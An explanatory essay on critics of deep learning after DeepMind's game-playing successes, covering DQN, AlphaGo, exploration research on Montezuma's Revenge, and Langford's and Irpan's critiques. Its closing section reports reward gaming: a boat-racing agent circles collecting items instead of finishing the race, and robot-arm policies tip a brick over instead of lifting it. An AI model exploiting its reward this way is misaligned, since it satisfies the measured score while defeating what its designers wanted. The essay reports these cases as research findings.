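# Skeptics of deep learning after its victories at games, and what became of their claims about robots and language

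## The Atari and Go results, and what the skeptics said of them

Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers by adjusting their numerical weights a little at a time to reduce an error. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Between 2013 and 2017 DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, combined the two in programs that matched or passed people at many Atari video games and then beat the strongest human players of the board game Go.

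Some journalists and researchers took the victories as a sign that machines with general ability were close. From 2016 to 2019, John Langford, Alex Irpan, Michael Jordan, Rodney Brooks and François Chollet, among others, gave reasons to doubt that success at games, or deep learning more broadly, had brought such machines close. Some of their doubts have held up better than others. Programs became far better at language, mostly through a method that the game programs had not used, while robots got better at walking and running sooner than at handling objects. Most of the arguments depend on details of how the game programs worked.

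### Learning from reward

A reinforcement learner works in a loop. It receives a description of the current situation, picks an action, and gets back a number, the reward, along with the next situation. The rule that picks the action is the policy, and in deep reinforcement learning a neural network supplies it. The aim is the largest total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the total from step t onward as

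Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a point that arrives a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point today.

Reinforcement learning is harder than learning from labeled examples for two reasons. First, the reward may come thousands of steps after the action that earned it, so the learner has to work out which action that was. Second, the learner's data depends on its own actions. A policy that always moves left produces data only about what is on the left, so the learner must sometimes try actions whose value it does not know, which is called exploration.

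### Atari games from the pixels

DeepMind's Atari program, the deep Q-network or DQN, learns a function Q(s, a): the discounted reward to expect after taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible from then on. Given an exact Q, playing well is easy, since the best action is the one with the highest value. DQN approaches it through a condition that the exact function must meet, the Bellman equation:

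Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

The value of an action equals the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action in the situation s′ that follows. Training adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared difference between its estimate of the action's value and the sum computed from what happened in the game.

The network's prediction and its training target both depend on the network's own estimates, so errors can compound, and earlier researchers had seen such training become unstable. Mnih and colleagues stabilized it with a replay memory that held the program's last million frames of play. The program trained on small random samples from this memory, which mixed old behavior with new and broke up runs of nearly identical frames.

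The network took the last four screens as input, shrunk to 84 by 84 gray pixels, and output one value for each joystick action. It had no built-in information about objects such as balls or spaceships. It explored crudely, starting with entirely random moves and dropping to one random move in ten over the first million frames. After 10 million frames of training, it beat every earlier learning method on six of seven games and a human expert on three.

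The 2015 version of DQN played 49 games. It outperformed earlier machine learning methods on 43 of them and reached over 75% of a professional human player's level on more than half, according to Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) in *From Pixels to Actions*, DeepMind's public account of the work. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, DQN learned to dig a tunnel at one end so that the ball bounced around behind the wall. Training ran for 200 million frames per game, and *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) converts the total of 9.8 billion frames into about 5.2 years of real play. That is nearly 39 days of nonstop play per game, whereas a person picks up Breakout quickly. A few games took longer to master, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success across a set of 57 Atari games to 2020.

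DeepMind called DQN a general-purpose learning agent. The learning method was general in that DeepMind used the same network design and settings for every game. But it trained the network afresh for each game, so a network that had mastered Breakout was no use at Boxing.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

Go has too many possible games for a program to search them all. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game, against 35 and 80 for chess. A program therefore needs to ignore most moves and judge a position without playing it out to the end. AlphaGo did both with neural networks, which DeepMind trained in stages.

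In the first stage of AlphaGo's training, a 13-layer network learned to predict strong players' moves from some 29 million positions in 160,000 games on an internet Go server. It predicted the move correctly in 57% of positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program.

The network then trained through self-play. Starting from the imitation weights, it played about 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself. The only reward was the result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training made the winning side's moves more likely and the losing side's less likely. After one day, the network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network.

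A separate network then learned to estimate who would win from a given position. Training it on complete human games failed because neighboring positions differ by a single stone and share one result, so the network memorized games. Its error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind instead generated over 30 million games of self-play and trained the network on one position from each, which nearly closed the gap between the two errors.

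During a match AlphaGo put the networks to work in a tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing one. The search ran many simulated lines of play. At each position s along a line it followed the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q is the average result so far of the lines that have gone through that move. P is the probability that the imitation network gives the move, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N(s) is the total number of tries for all moves in that position, and c is a constant, which DeepMind set to 5. The second term is a bonus for plausible moves that the search has rarely tried.

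Suppose a position has had 100 tries. A favored move with P = 0.4, 60 tries and an average result of 0.5 scores 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83, where the second number is the bonus. A less likely move with P = 0.1, 4 tries and an average of 0.45 scores 0.45 + 1.0 = 1.45, so the search tries it next. As tries accumulate, the bonus shrinks and the choice depends increasingly on the average results.

At the end of each line of play it searched, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate of the position with the result of a quick playout to the end of the game by a much smaller, faster policy. It used this average to update its estimates for the moves in that line. When the search ended, it played the move it had tried most often.

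Reinforcement learning through self-play improved the value estimates of the AlphaGo program used in the match, but human games still guided which moves it searched. The search did better with move probabilities from the network trained to imitate human players than with those from the stronger self-play network. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider a wider range of good moves.

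AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 a larger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. Forecasters had thought it would be at least a decade before a program beat any professional.

### Removing the human games

During the Lee Sedol match, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis guessed that AlphaGo could reach a superhuman level without any human games in "a few months or so", a remark quoted by a participant in *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* (2016), a thread on the forum LessWrong. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), presented AlphaGo Zero, which reached that level in three days. It used no human game records, hand-designed descriptions of the board or quick playouts. It also merged AlphaGo's two networks into one,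 which took in the board and output move probabilities p and an expected result v.

For every move of self-play, AlphaGo Zero ran a search of 1,600 simulations. The search's own move probabilities, π, were usually better than the network's first guess. Training then pulled the network toward what the search had found and toward the way the game had ended, z, by reducing

(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. A better network made for a better search, and the better search gave the network a better target. AlphaGo Zero overtook the program that had beaten Lee Sedol after 36 hours of training, and after 72 hours it won a match against it 100–0.

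Even the finished program relied heavily on searching ahead through possible moves. After a longer training run of 40 days, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. The same network, playing its first choice of move without search, was rated 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had played Fan Hui.

Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, which dropped most of the features of AlphaGo Zero that were specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero had exploited the fact that a Go board looks the same when rotated or reflected. AlphaZero did not, and it used almost identical settings for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), though again with a separate network for each. After four hours of training in chess, it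 surpassed Stockfish, a champion program that people had refined by hand for years. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, while examining 80 thousand positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

| System | Human data | Its own play in training |
|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | none | 200 million frames for each of 49 games |
| AlphaGo (2016) | 160,000 games | about 1.3 million games for the policy, over 30 million for the value estimate |
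| AlphaGo Zero (2017), short run | none | 4.9 million games in 3 days |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017), long run | none | 29 million games in 40 days |
| AlphaZero (2017), chess | none | 44 million games in 9 hours |
| AlphaZero (2017), shogi | none | 24 million games in 12 hours |
| AlphaZero (2017), Go | none | 21 million games in 34 hours |

A method's sample efficiency is how little experience it needs to reach a given level, and these figures are poor by human standards. In another LessWrong thread, *AlphaGo: Mastering the ancient game of Go with Machine Learning* (2016), one commenter guessed that a Go professional might know 100,000 games at most, and others thought even that was too many. AlphaGo Zero's short run used about fifty times that number.

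### What a fixed game supplies

In Atari games, Go, chess and shogi, the rules, goal and scoring are the same in training and testing. AlphaGo Zero began without human examples but with some built-in knowledge of Go. Silver and colleagues listed what someone would have to replace before the program could learn a different game. The main item is perfect knowledge of the rules, which the search uses to work out the position after any sequence of moves, identify legal moves and score a finished board.

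Because the rules of Go and Atari games never change, every practice game stays relevant, including those from the first hour. The rules also provide a perfect simulator, a program that computes what would happen after any action, so AlphaGo could try a move, see where it led and take it back. Nobody needs to judge whether the program did well, because a Go game has a winner and an Atari game shows an exact score. Practice is also practically unlimited, since it requires only computing time. AlphaZero could play 44 million chess games in nine hours because DeepMind had 5,000 of Google's specialized AI chips playing them.

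DQN used less of this than the board game programs did. It chose its moves from the screen alone, without looking ahead through the game's code. But it still had the exact score and could restart the game without limit.

A robot arm has much less to learn from than a Go program. It can practice only in real time, and practice wears out its joints. Simulators of friction and contact are approximate, and someone has to decide how to score a half-folded shirt. Conversation has no score, and no program computes exactly how a person will reply. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues call their approach "most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information", games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both see the whole board. They add that very similar algorithms had proved effective in robotics and industrial control, so they did not think the approach was limited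 to games.

### The reaction in 2016

DeepMind had expressed broad but carefully worded hopes for its technology from the start. In 2015, Kumaran and Hassabis imagined that technology like DQN would one day let a person ask Google to plan a backpacking trip through Europe. The AlphaGo paper closes with the hope of human-level performance in "other seemingly intractable artificial intelligence domains".

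Newspapers and websites were less careful. The Irish Times (2016) said in January that techniques like AlphaGo's could help develop robotics and study the weather, though it also quoted Ryan Calo of the University of Washington, who doubted that the program had anything like human understanding. After the Lee Sedol match, Langford gave two examples of what he called giddy overstatement in *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI*. Wired had announced that machines had conquered the last games. Slashdot, a technology news site, had gone further and claimed that "we don't need any big new breakthroughs to get to true AI".

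A more serious case for AlphaGo rested on how the program had learned. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but its technology proved useful for little besides chess. In *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen said the real question was whether the advances behind AlphaGo's win had wider uses, and he thought they did. Most commentators had dwelt instead on how much harder Go is than chess, or on how early the win had come. Chess programs had long relied on values that people assigned to the pieces, such as three pawns for a knight, whereas AlphaGo had learned to judge positions from examples and practice. The same kind of network already recognized photographs.

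AlphaZero later supported part of this. It mastered chess and shogi using a method built for Go, with almost no changes, whereas Deep Blue could never have switched games this way. But chess and shogi provide the same four aids as Go, so AlphaZero's success could not show how well the method would work without them.

Participants in the LessWrong thread on AlphaGo, which began before the Lee Sedol match, had already reached the central disagreement. One side reasoned from the brain, which uses similar circuitry for vision and most other thinking. If networks that could see could now also play Go, they argued, superhuman skill at everything else was getting near. A critic replied that people could have made the same argument when programs first won at checkers or chess. Another participant held that a machine could now learn to do better at any human task "given a sufficient source of training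 data". That claim depends mostly on its condition, because a program can generate data from a game for as long as the computer runs, but data for housework or conversation has to come from somewhere else.

### Five critics and three claims

The five critics held different positions. Langford, a machine learning researcher at Microsoft, congratulated DeepMind in 2016 but argued that its Atari program explored too locally, and that exploration was only one of several unsolved problems. Irpan, who worked on robot learning at Google, wrote in 2018 that deep reinforcement learning usually disappointed outside favorable settings, though he remained optimistic about his field in the long run. Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at Berkeley, complained the same year that demonstrations of narrow skills were drawing attention away from harder problems, such as meaning and reasoning in language.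 Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, warned that people see a machine perform one task and wrongly assume it has a broader competence. Chollet, a Google engineer, proposed in 2019 to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

Not all of the skeptics contrasted games with robots or language. Langford's post mentions neither robots nor language, and Chollet contrasted familiar tasks with new ones, regardless of the kind of task. Irpan did compare games directly with robots. Brooks wrote about both robots and language, and Jordan about language, but largely as old problems that remained unsolved. *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, a list of skeptical arguments by the research group AI Impacts, likewise gives robot arms and open-ended question answering as examples of lack of progress.

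The skeptics made three separate claims, which readers often take for one. The narrowest is that the game programs' methods, which were trial and error against a score, self-play, and search through known rules, would do poorly wherever the simulator is imperfect and the score is vague. This is close to Irpan's view of the technology in 2018. A robot or language program that owed its skill mainly to those methods would count against the claim.

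A broader claim is that deep learning as a whole would stall on robots and language. Deep learning also includes imitating people and predicting text, which need no score or opponent, so a network trained that way could master language without disproving the narrower claim about game methods. The psychologist Gary Marcus came nearer to the broad claim than most of the five. AI Impacts cites his 2018 arguments that deep learning needs too much data and has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure, such as that of a sentence. Irpan was further from the broad claim, since he was optimistic about the long run. AI Impacts also warns that it lists works whether or not their authors conclude that current methods will fall short, so being listed doesn't prove that someone predicted failure.

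The remaining claim, that winning a game is weak evidence of general ability, is about what people can infer from a victory and is not a forecast. It would still hold if someone built a generally able machine by some other route. To refute it, someone would have to show that programs that excel at fixed games also tend to do well at tasks they have never encountered. Brooks and Chollet both made versions of this claim, as did the LessWrong critic who brought up checkers.

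## Langford in 2016: why Go and some Atari games were favorable cases

Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reprinted Langford's few-paragraph post as part of *The Solution to AI, What Real Researchers Do*, by Langford, Meyer and Guzdial (2016). In separate arguments about Go and Atari, Langford suggested that the problems happened to suit DeepMind's methods.

For about a decade, Go programmers had known that a program could judge a position surprisingly well by finishing the game many times with random moves and counting the wins. Tree search built on these random playouts was unusually effective in Go, and AlphaGo used a refined version of it. Langford therefore thought it unclear whether AlphaGo's method would carry over to board games where random playouts work less well. His answer was "Maybe? It will be interesting to see."

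Langford pointed out that DeepMind's program was unimpressive on about a quarter of the Atari games. He guessed that it explored only locally, usually choosing the move it rated highest and occasionally making a random one. Such an agent can learn when the reward soon follows the action that earned it, or when a series of small improvements leads to good play. Methods that explore globally keep track of what they have not yet tried and plan how to reach it. Theorists had shown in 1993, 1998 and 2006 that global exploration can be exponentially more efficient.

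Langford thought researchers in the area generally understood how much remained unsolved, but he feared the exaggerated news reports would lead to disappointment and a bust for the field.

### Local and global exploration

DQN's rule of making an occasional random move has the name epsilon-greedy, where ε is the probability that a move is random.

A chain of steps shows where this fails. Suppose an agent must take 20 correct steps in a row to reach the only reward. It has two actions at each step, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Acting at random, it gets all 20 steps right with probability 1/2²⁰, so it needs about a million attempts on average. With 30 steps it would need about a billion.

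Epsilon-greedy can do even worse. Until the first reward arrives, the agent has no evidence favoring either action, so its ranking of them is arbitrary. With ε at 0.1, it takes the lower-ranked action only 5% of the time. If its ranking were wrong at 10 of the 20 steps and stayed wrong, each attempt would have about a 6 in 100 trillion chance of success.

The agent could instead keep a table of which actions it has tried in each position and where they led. On each attempt, it walks to the farthest position it knows how to reach and tries something new there. A wrong action uses up one attempt, and the agent never needs to repeat it. It can make at most 20 mistakes, so it reaches the reward by the 21st attempt, after no more than 230 total steps. For a chain of n steps, the limit is n + 1 attempts and n(n + 3)/2 steps. If actions sometimes had random results, the agent would have to try each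 one several times, but the total would still be polynomial in n, growing like a power of n rather than like 2ⁿ.

Go has no such chain. Every game of self-play ends with a winner, so even two players who move at random get a useful result each time. AlphaGo's search also explored much as Langford recommended, by giving a bonus to plausible moves it had rarely tried. It could count its tries because the exact rules let it return to any position in its search. Breakout is easy to explore because a paddle that moves at random sometimes hits the ball, so points arrive early.

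### Why the global methods needed tables

The guarantees for global exploration rest on counting. The more often an agent has tried an action in a situation, the less uncertain it is about the result, and the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the count. A typical method therefore adds a bonus to the value of each action a in situation x:

bonus = β / √N(x, a)

where N(x, a) is the number of times the agent has tried that action there and β sets the size of the bonus. This requires a table with an entry for every situation, and it works if the agent keeps coming back to the same ones.

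An agent that sees the screen of a video game rarely meets the same situation twice. As Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) explain in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, this is typical of large problems, so nearly every count is zero and every screen looks equally new. A neural network copes with new screens by generalizing, since training on one screen also changes its estimates for similar ones. But unlike a table of counts, its estimates don't record how often the agent has tried an action. A value near zero may mean that the agent has tried the action a thousand times without reward, or that it has never tried it. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) states that the counting method typical of the theory is "not applicable" once a fitted function replaces the table of values.

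Langford gave this as his reason for changing fields after his 2006 paper on exploration. He moved to contextual bandits, simpler problems in which the agent sees a situation, chooses one action and gets its reward immediately. By 2016 he had learned enough from that work to return to sequences of actions, at least where actions have predictable results, but he described the solution as still far from practical.

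### Go, a hard Atari game and a robot arm

Several things, including exploration, are easier in Go than elsewhere. Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, lacks some of Go's advantages, and a robot arm lacks nearly all of them.

| | Go | Montezuma's Revenge | Robot arm picking up objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of an action | exact, from the rules | exact, unless testers add randomness | uncertain, since objects slip and roll |
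| What the player sees | the whole board | one room at a time | whatever its sensors pick up |
| Choice of actions | about 250 legal moves | 18 joystick actions | continuous movements of several joints |
| Practice | exact simulator | exact simulator | real time, or an approximate simulator |
| Reward | a winner in every game | points, often hundreds of actions apart | whatever people define and measure |
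| Human examples | large archives of online games | recordings of expert play | people must record them |

Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, made a similar comparison in his 2017 essay "AlphaGo, in context", which checked whether the features that make Go convenient also hold for a robot that picks objects. Stein (2018), in *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World*, likewise saw a "massive difference" between a program that plays chess and a robot that solves practical tasks. Go also suited the networks available at the time. *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), a blogger's analysis of the program of that name, treats Go as special partly because it could build on the success of convolutional networks, which had already worked well on images.

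Human examples were the least essential of the conveniences in the table, because AlphaGo Zero learned to play without them within 19 months of the Lee Sedol match. Every version of AlphaGo still relied on an exact simulator and on games having a clear winner.

### The answer on board games

Langford had asked whether the method would extend to other board games. It did in December 2017, when AlphaZero beat leading programs at chess and shogi. Chess was a fair test, because its strongest programs used a different kind of search and random playouts had never worked well there. But by then DeepMind had removed the playouts, the part that Langford thought peculiar to Go, and the method relied on a learned judgment of the position alone.

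AlphaGo's successors did much worse on Langford's other problem. MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind program, played Atari games using a search like AlphaZero's and a model of each game it had learned itself. It beat the human benchmark on 51 of 57 games, but *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reports that it scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge.

### Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through rooms full of traps and collects keys that open doors. The first level has 24 rooms. Even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between some rewards. Most early programs averaged close to zero points, while an average person scored 4,753. Four methods that appeared between 2016 and 2020 raised the programs' scores.

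**Pseudo-counts.** Three months after Langford's post, Bellemare and colleagues at DeepMind found a way to count without a table. They trained a model to estimate how probable each screen is, given the screens the agent has seen so far. Suppose the model gives a screen a probability of 2%, and one more sighting raises this to 2.97%. A plain tally would change in the same way on going from 2 sightings in 100 to 3 in 101, so the screen gets a pseudo-count of 2. In general, if the probability is ρ before the sighting and ρ′ after it, the pseudo-count is

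N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

A screen that the agent has never seen can still have a high pseudo-count if it resembles familiar ones. The agent earns the game's own reward plus a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the screen's pseudo-count. The bonus is 0.5 for a screen with a pseudo-count of zero and about 0.005 for one with a pseudo-count of 100. Within 50 million frames, a version of DQN with this bonus learned to get through 15 rooms, and one run consistently scored 6,600. The method assumes that screens the model treats as similar are also similar for the purpose of exploring, and Bellemare and colleagues left open how to choose a model for which this is true.

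*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) measures novelty with two neural networks. One, whose random weights never change, turns each screen into a list of numbers. The other trains to reproduce those numbers on the screens that the agent visits. Its error is small for familiar kinds of screen and large for new ones, so the error can serve as the exploration bonus.

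Earlier researchers had rewarded agents for failing to predict the next screen, but an agent can collect that reward forever from anything random, such as a television showing static. When Burda and colleagues tried such a bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, the agent went back and forth between two rooms. They had set the game to repeat the agent's last action at random, a common precaution against memorized sequences of moves, so the agent could not predict when it would cross. The fixed random network avoids this problem because it always gives the same output for the same screen.

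With this bonus, the average score rose to 8,152. The method was the first to beat the average person without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. But it depended on practice being easy to get, since most of the experiments used 128 copies of the game and nearly two billion frames, about a year of nonstop play.

The agent also seldom finished the first level, which has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, and each key disappears when used. The last room lies behind two doors, so the player must save two keys and pass up easier doors that would give an immediate reward. The agent rarely did this. Burda and colleagues concluded that their bonus handles local exploration, such as deciding whether to touch an object, but not "global exploration" over long periods.

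*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) argues that agents failed because they forgot how to reach promising places, or took random actions on the way back and never arrived. The paper's program, Go-Explore, works much like the agent with the table in the chain example. It keeps an archive of places it has reached, picks one, goes back to it, takes 100 random actions from there and adds any new places to the archive. The program shrinks each screen until similar ones become identical, which keeps the archive small enough for a table.

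Go-Explore returns to an earlier point in the game by loading a saved state. Once it has found good routes, a second stage trains a neural network to imitate them while the game randomly repeats some actions, so that the network does not rely on exact timing. This version averaged 43,791 points. With hand-written code that picked out the room, the player's position, the keys and the level, the average rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million.

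Reloading requires a simulator, so Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that learned to walk back to places without reloading. It averaged 97,728 points, again with help from hand-written code.

To build Agent57, DeepMind's Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues trained 32 policies together. Some were rewarded heavily for novelty and others only for points. Their discount factors, which set how much later rewards counted, ranged from 0.99 to 0.9999. A simple statistical procedure tracked which policies were scoring best and used them more often. The novelty bonus combined a measure of novelty within the current game with one, based on random network distillation, that covered the whole of training.

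Agent57 averaged 9,352 points on Montezuma's Revenge and was the first program to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games. Skiing, the last game on which it passed the benchmark, took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of nonstop play. DeepMind tested Agent57 without random repeats of its actions, an easier condition than the one used to test Go-Explore. A successor described in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) needed about 200 times less experience, or two to three months of play per game.

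| Method | Average score | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 4,753 | |
| Pseudo-counts (2016) | 3,700 | a model of which screens are alike |
| Random network distillation (2018) | 8,152 | about two billion frames |
| Go-Explore (2020) | 43,791 | reloading saved states |
| Go-Explore with hand-written code (2020) | 1,731,645 | reloading, plus knowledge of the game |
| Go-Explore without reloading (2020) | 97,728 | knowledge of the game |
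| Agent57 (2020) | 9,352 | billions of frames, no random repeats |

The highest scores came from the methods that made most use of the simulator or of human knowledge of the game, so they are weak evidence of how an agent would explore without such help. Ecoffet and colleagues also tried Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm with nine joints. The arm had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors, and it earned a reward only when the object was in place. A standard reinforcement learning method found no reward in a billion frames, and neither did an agent with a counting bonus. Go-Explore found ways to do the task for every shelf, and the policies it then trained succeeded 99% of the time. However, it read the positions of the gripper, doors and latches from the simulator's internal data, and it returned to earlier states by resetting the simulator, which would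 be impossible in a real kitchen.

### How much exploration explained

Langford's guess about the weak Atari games was partly right. Bellemare and colleagues tested it almost directly. They trained A3C, another DeepMind method, on 60 games, and on 15 of them it failed to score at least 50% better than random play. That is a quarter of the games, the same share Langford had noticed for DQN. With the pseudo-count bonus, the number fell to 10, so better exploration fixed a third of the failures, although a stronger bonus might have fixed more.

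Many other games needed no new kind of exploration. R2D2, a 2018 DeepMind program with no novelty bonus, beat the human benchmark on 52 of 57 games through better training and far more play. Skiing was hard because the program learned the result only at the end of a run, including a five-second penalty for each missed gate. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues brought a version of R2D2 close to the human score on Skiing by raising the discount factor to 0.9999.

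Even Montezuma's Revenge was a mixed case. Burda and colleagues noted that an agent moving at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. Programs that trained for tens of millions of steps could therefore find rewards but still fail to learn from them. Later methods with no special exploration technique reliably averaged about 2,500 points.

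The guess best fits Pitfall, a jungle game with even rarer rewards. R2D2, MuZero and random network distillation failed to score in it, but Go-Explore averaged 6,954 points and Agent57 averaged 18,756, both above the human average of about 6,460.

### Langford's later research

The methods that beat Montezuma's Revenge had no proof that they would explore efficiently from images. Langford and others at Microsoft and elsewhere kept working on methods with such proofs.

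Their main idea was that complicated observations can come from a simple situation. A camera never takes the same picture of a room twice, but the robot may be in one of only a few places. *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019, with Langford as a co-author) presented a method that learns a function to convert each observation into the hidden situation behind it. Once the function is accurate, the agent can use a table again. The method was exponentially more efficient than Q-learning (the basis of DQN) with simple random exploration, even when Q-learning could see the hidden situations directly.

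The proof needed restrictive assumptions. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Henaff and colleagues, 2019), which Langford also co-wrote, removed several of them. Its algorithm, HOMER, trains a model to tell real steps from fake ones. A real step consists of an observation, an action and the observation that followed, while a fake step takes its last observation from a different step. To tell them apart, the model must sort observations into a small number of categories, and it groups those that the agent reaches in the same ways. HOMER then trains a policy to reach each category, uses these policies to explore one step further, and repeats.

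They tested HOMER on a harder version of the chain, with 100 steps and ten actions at each step. One wrong action rules out the main reward for the rest of the attempt. It can also bring a small immediate reward, which can lead the agent away from the correct sequence. Random play succeeds with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. HOMER consistently found a nearly optimal policy and did better than popular methods, including one with an exploration bonus.

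This combines exploration with function fitting in the way Langford had found missing in 2016, though under conditions that real problems may not meet. The proof assumes that every observation reveals which hidden situation the agent is in and that the agent can reach each situation with reasonable probability. It also bounds how much experience the agent needs, and one term in that bound grows with the eighth power of the number of categories, so doubling the categories multiplies the term by 256. In the test, each observation was a list of 128 numbers, not a camera image.

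*Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls count-based exploration principled but still "not the dominant approach used in practice", and proposes a simpler way to count. Each time the agent visits a situation, the method flips a set of virtual coins worth +1 or −1, and a network learns to predict their average. After n visits, the square of that average is about 1/n, so the count can be estimated from the network's output. The method did well on Montezuma's Revenge and on eight simulated control problems.

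## Irpan in 2018: why deep reinforcement learning often failed outside games

In February 2018, Alex Irpan published *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, a list of problems that included exploration, Langford's main worry about the Atari program. When people asked Irpan whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and he thought this answer was right at least 70% of the time. He wanted more people to join the field, but he had repeatedly seen newcomers underestimate its difficulty. He collected failures because researchers publish their successes but rarely their failures.

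### The cost of practice

Irpan began with Atari, where an agent can easily get a lot of practice. In *Rainbow*, Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) had combined DQN with six improvements that other researchers had found separately. They put scores from different games on one scale, with random play at 0% and a human expert's average at 100%, and took the median over 57 games. Irpan read from their graph that Rainbow passed 100% at about 18 million frames. At 60 frames a second, that is about 83 hours of play for each game, whereas most people pick up an Atari game within minutes.

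The text of the Rainbow paper does not give the 18 million figure, but its other numbers are consistent with it. After 7 million frames, Rainbow matched DQN's final median of 79%, and after 44 million it passed the 164% reached by the best of the other programs. As Irpan said, 18 million was good by the standards of the field. The previous record was 70 million, and the original DQN never reached 100% in 200 million frames.

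The human benchmark was also fairly low. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) compared Rainbow's scores with human world records instead of an expert's average. Rainbow's median score fell to 4.2%, and it beat the record in only two games.

Irpan's other figure, 6,400 CPU hours to learn simulated running, is rougher. It is based on *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, in which Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) trained simulated bodies to cross obstacle courses. The reward was mostly for forward speed, and the program generated a new course for every attempt. A two-legged walker learned to jump hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms, although no part of the reward was specifically for jumping or crouching. Irpan multiplied 64 parallel workers by 100 hours and assumed that each worker was one processor, which the paper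 doesn't specify, so the figure is accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

Irpan was impressed that the simulated bodies learned to run at all. But the programs received the position and speed of every joint directly, so they did not have to interpret camera images. Even the standard simulated tasks of this kind took between 100,000 and 10 million steps to learn. A simulator can supply that much practice, but Irpan thought most practical problems had no comparable source of it.

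### What planning could do instead

People who only wanted a good result often had a better option than deep reinforcement learning. In 2012 Yuval Tassa and colleagues had controlled similar simulated bodies with model predictive control, which involves no training. At each step the controller uses the simulator to predict where a series of motor commands would lead, adjusts the commands to improve the outcome, carries out the first one and plans again. It ran in nearly real time on 2012 computers, and Irpan thought the resulting movements compared well with those in Heess and colleagues' work. Ordinary tree search also beat DQN at Atari when researchers let it look ahead using the game's own code.

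Irpan admitted that neither comparison was fair, because the planners could consult an exact simulator and the learners could not. His practical point was that a method that assumes almost nothing about a problem has to discover by trial and error what an engineer could have written down. Boston Dynamics was mostly using classical control methods at the time for its walking robots, which many people credited to reinforcement learning. The company has since adopted reinforcement learning as well.

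He also looked for companies that used deep reinforcement learning in their products or operations, and found two clear cases, both at Google. The company used it to cut the power use of its data centers and in a service that designed image-recognition networks automatically.

### Rewards that pay for the wrong thing

Outside games someone has to design the reward, and there are two basic ways to do it. A sparse reward pays only for reaching the goal, such as one point when a robot has stacked a block. A shaped reward also pays for getting closer. In a standard exercise called Reacher, where a two-part arm has to touch a target, the reward at each step is roughly

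r = −(distance from the tip of the arm to the target) − (a small charge for effort)

A sparse reward is hard to find by chance because an agent acting at random almost never completes a long chain of correct steps. A shaped reward gives the agent something to learn from immediately, but it may reinforce unwanted behavior.

Irpan's best-known example comes from a boat-racing game that OpenAI used. The game gave points for passing checkpoints and for picking up items that helped the boat go faster. The agent learned to collect the items over and over, because this earned more points than finishing the race.

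In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), a simulated arm with a three-fingered gripper had to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. The reward for lifting depended on the height of the brick's bottom face. Tipping the brick over also raises that face, and some policies learned to do that instead of lifting it. The arm eventually learned to stack with a reward made up of many separately weighted terms, which Irpan guessed had taken a lot of time to design.

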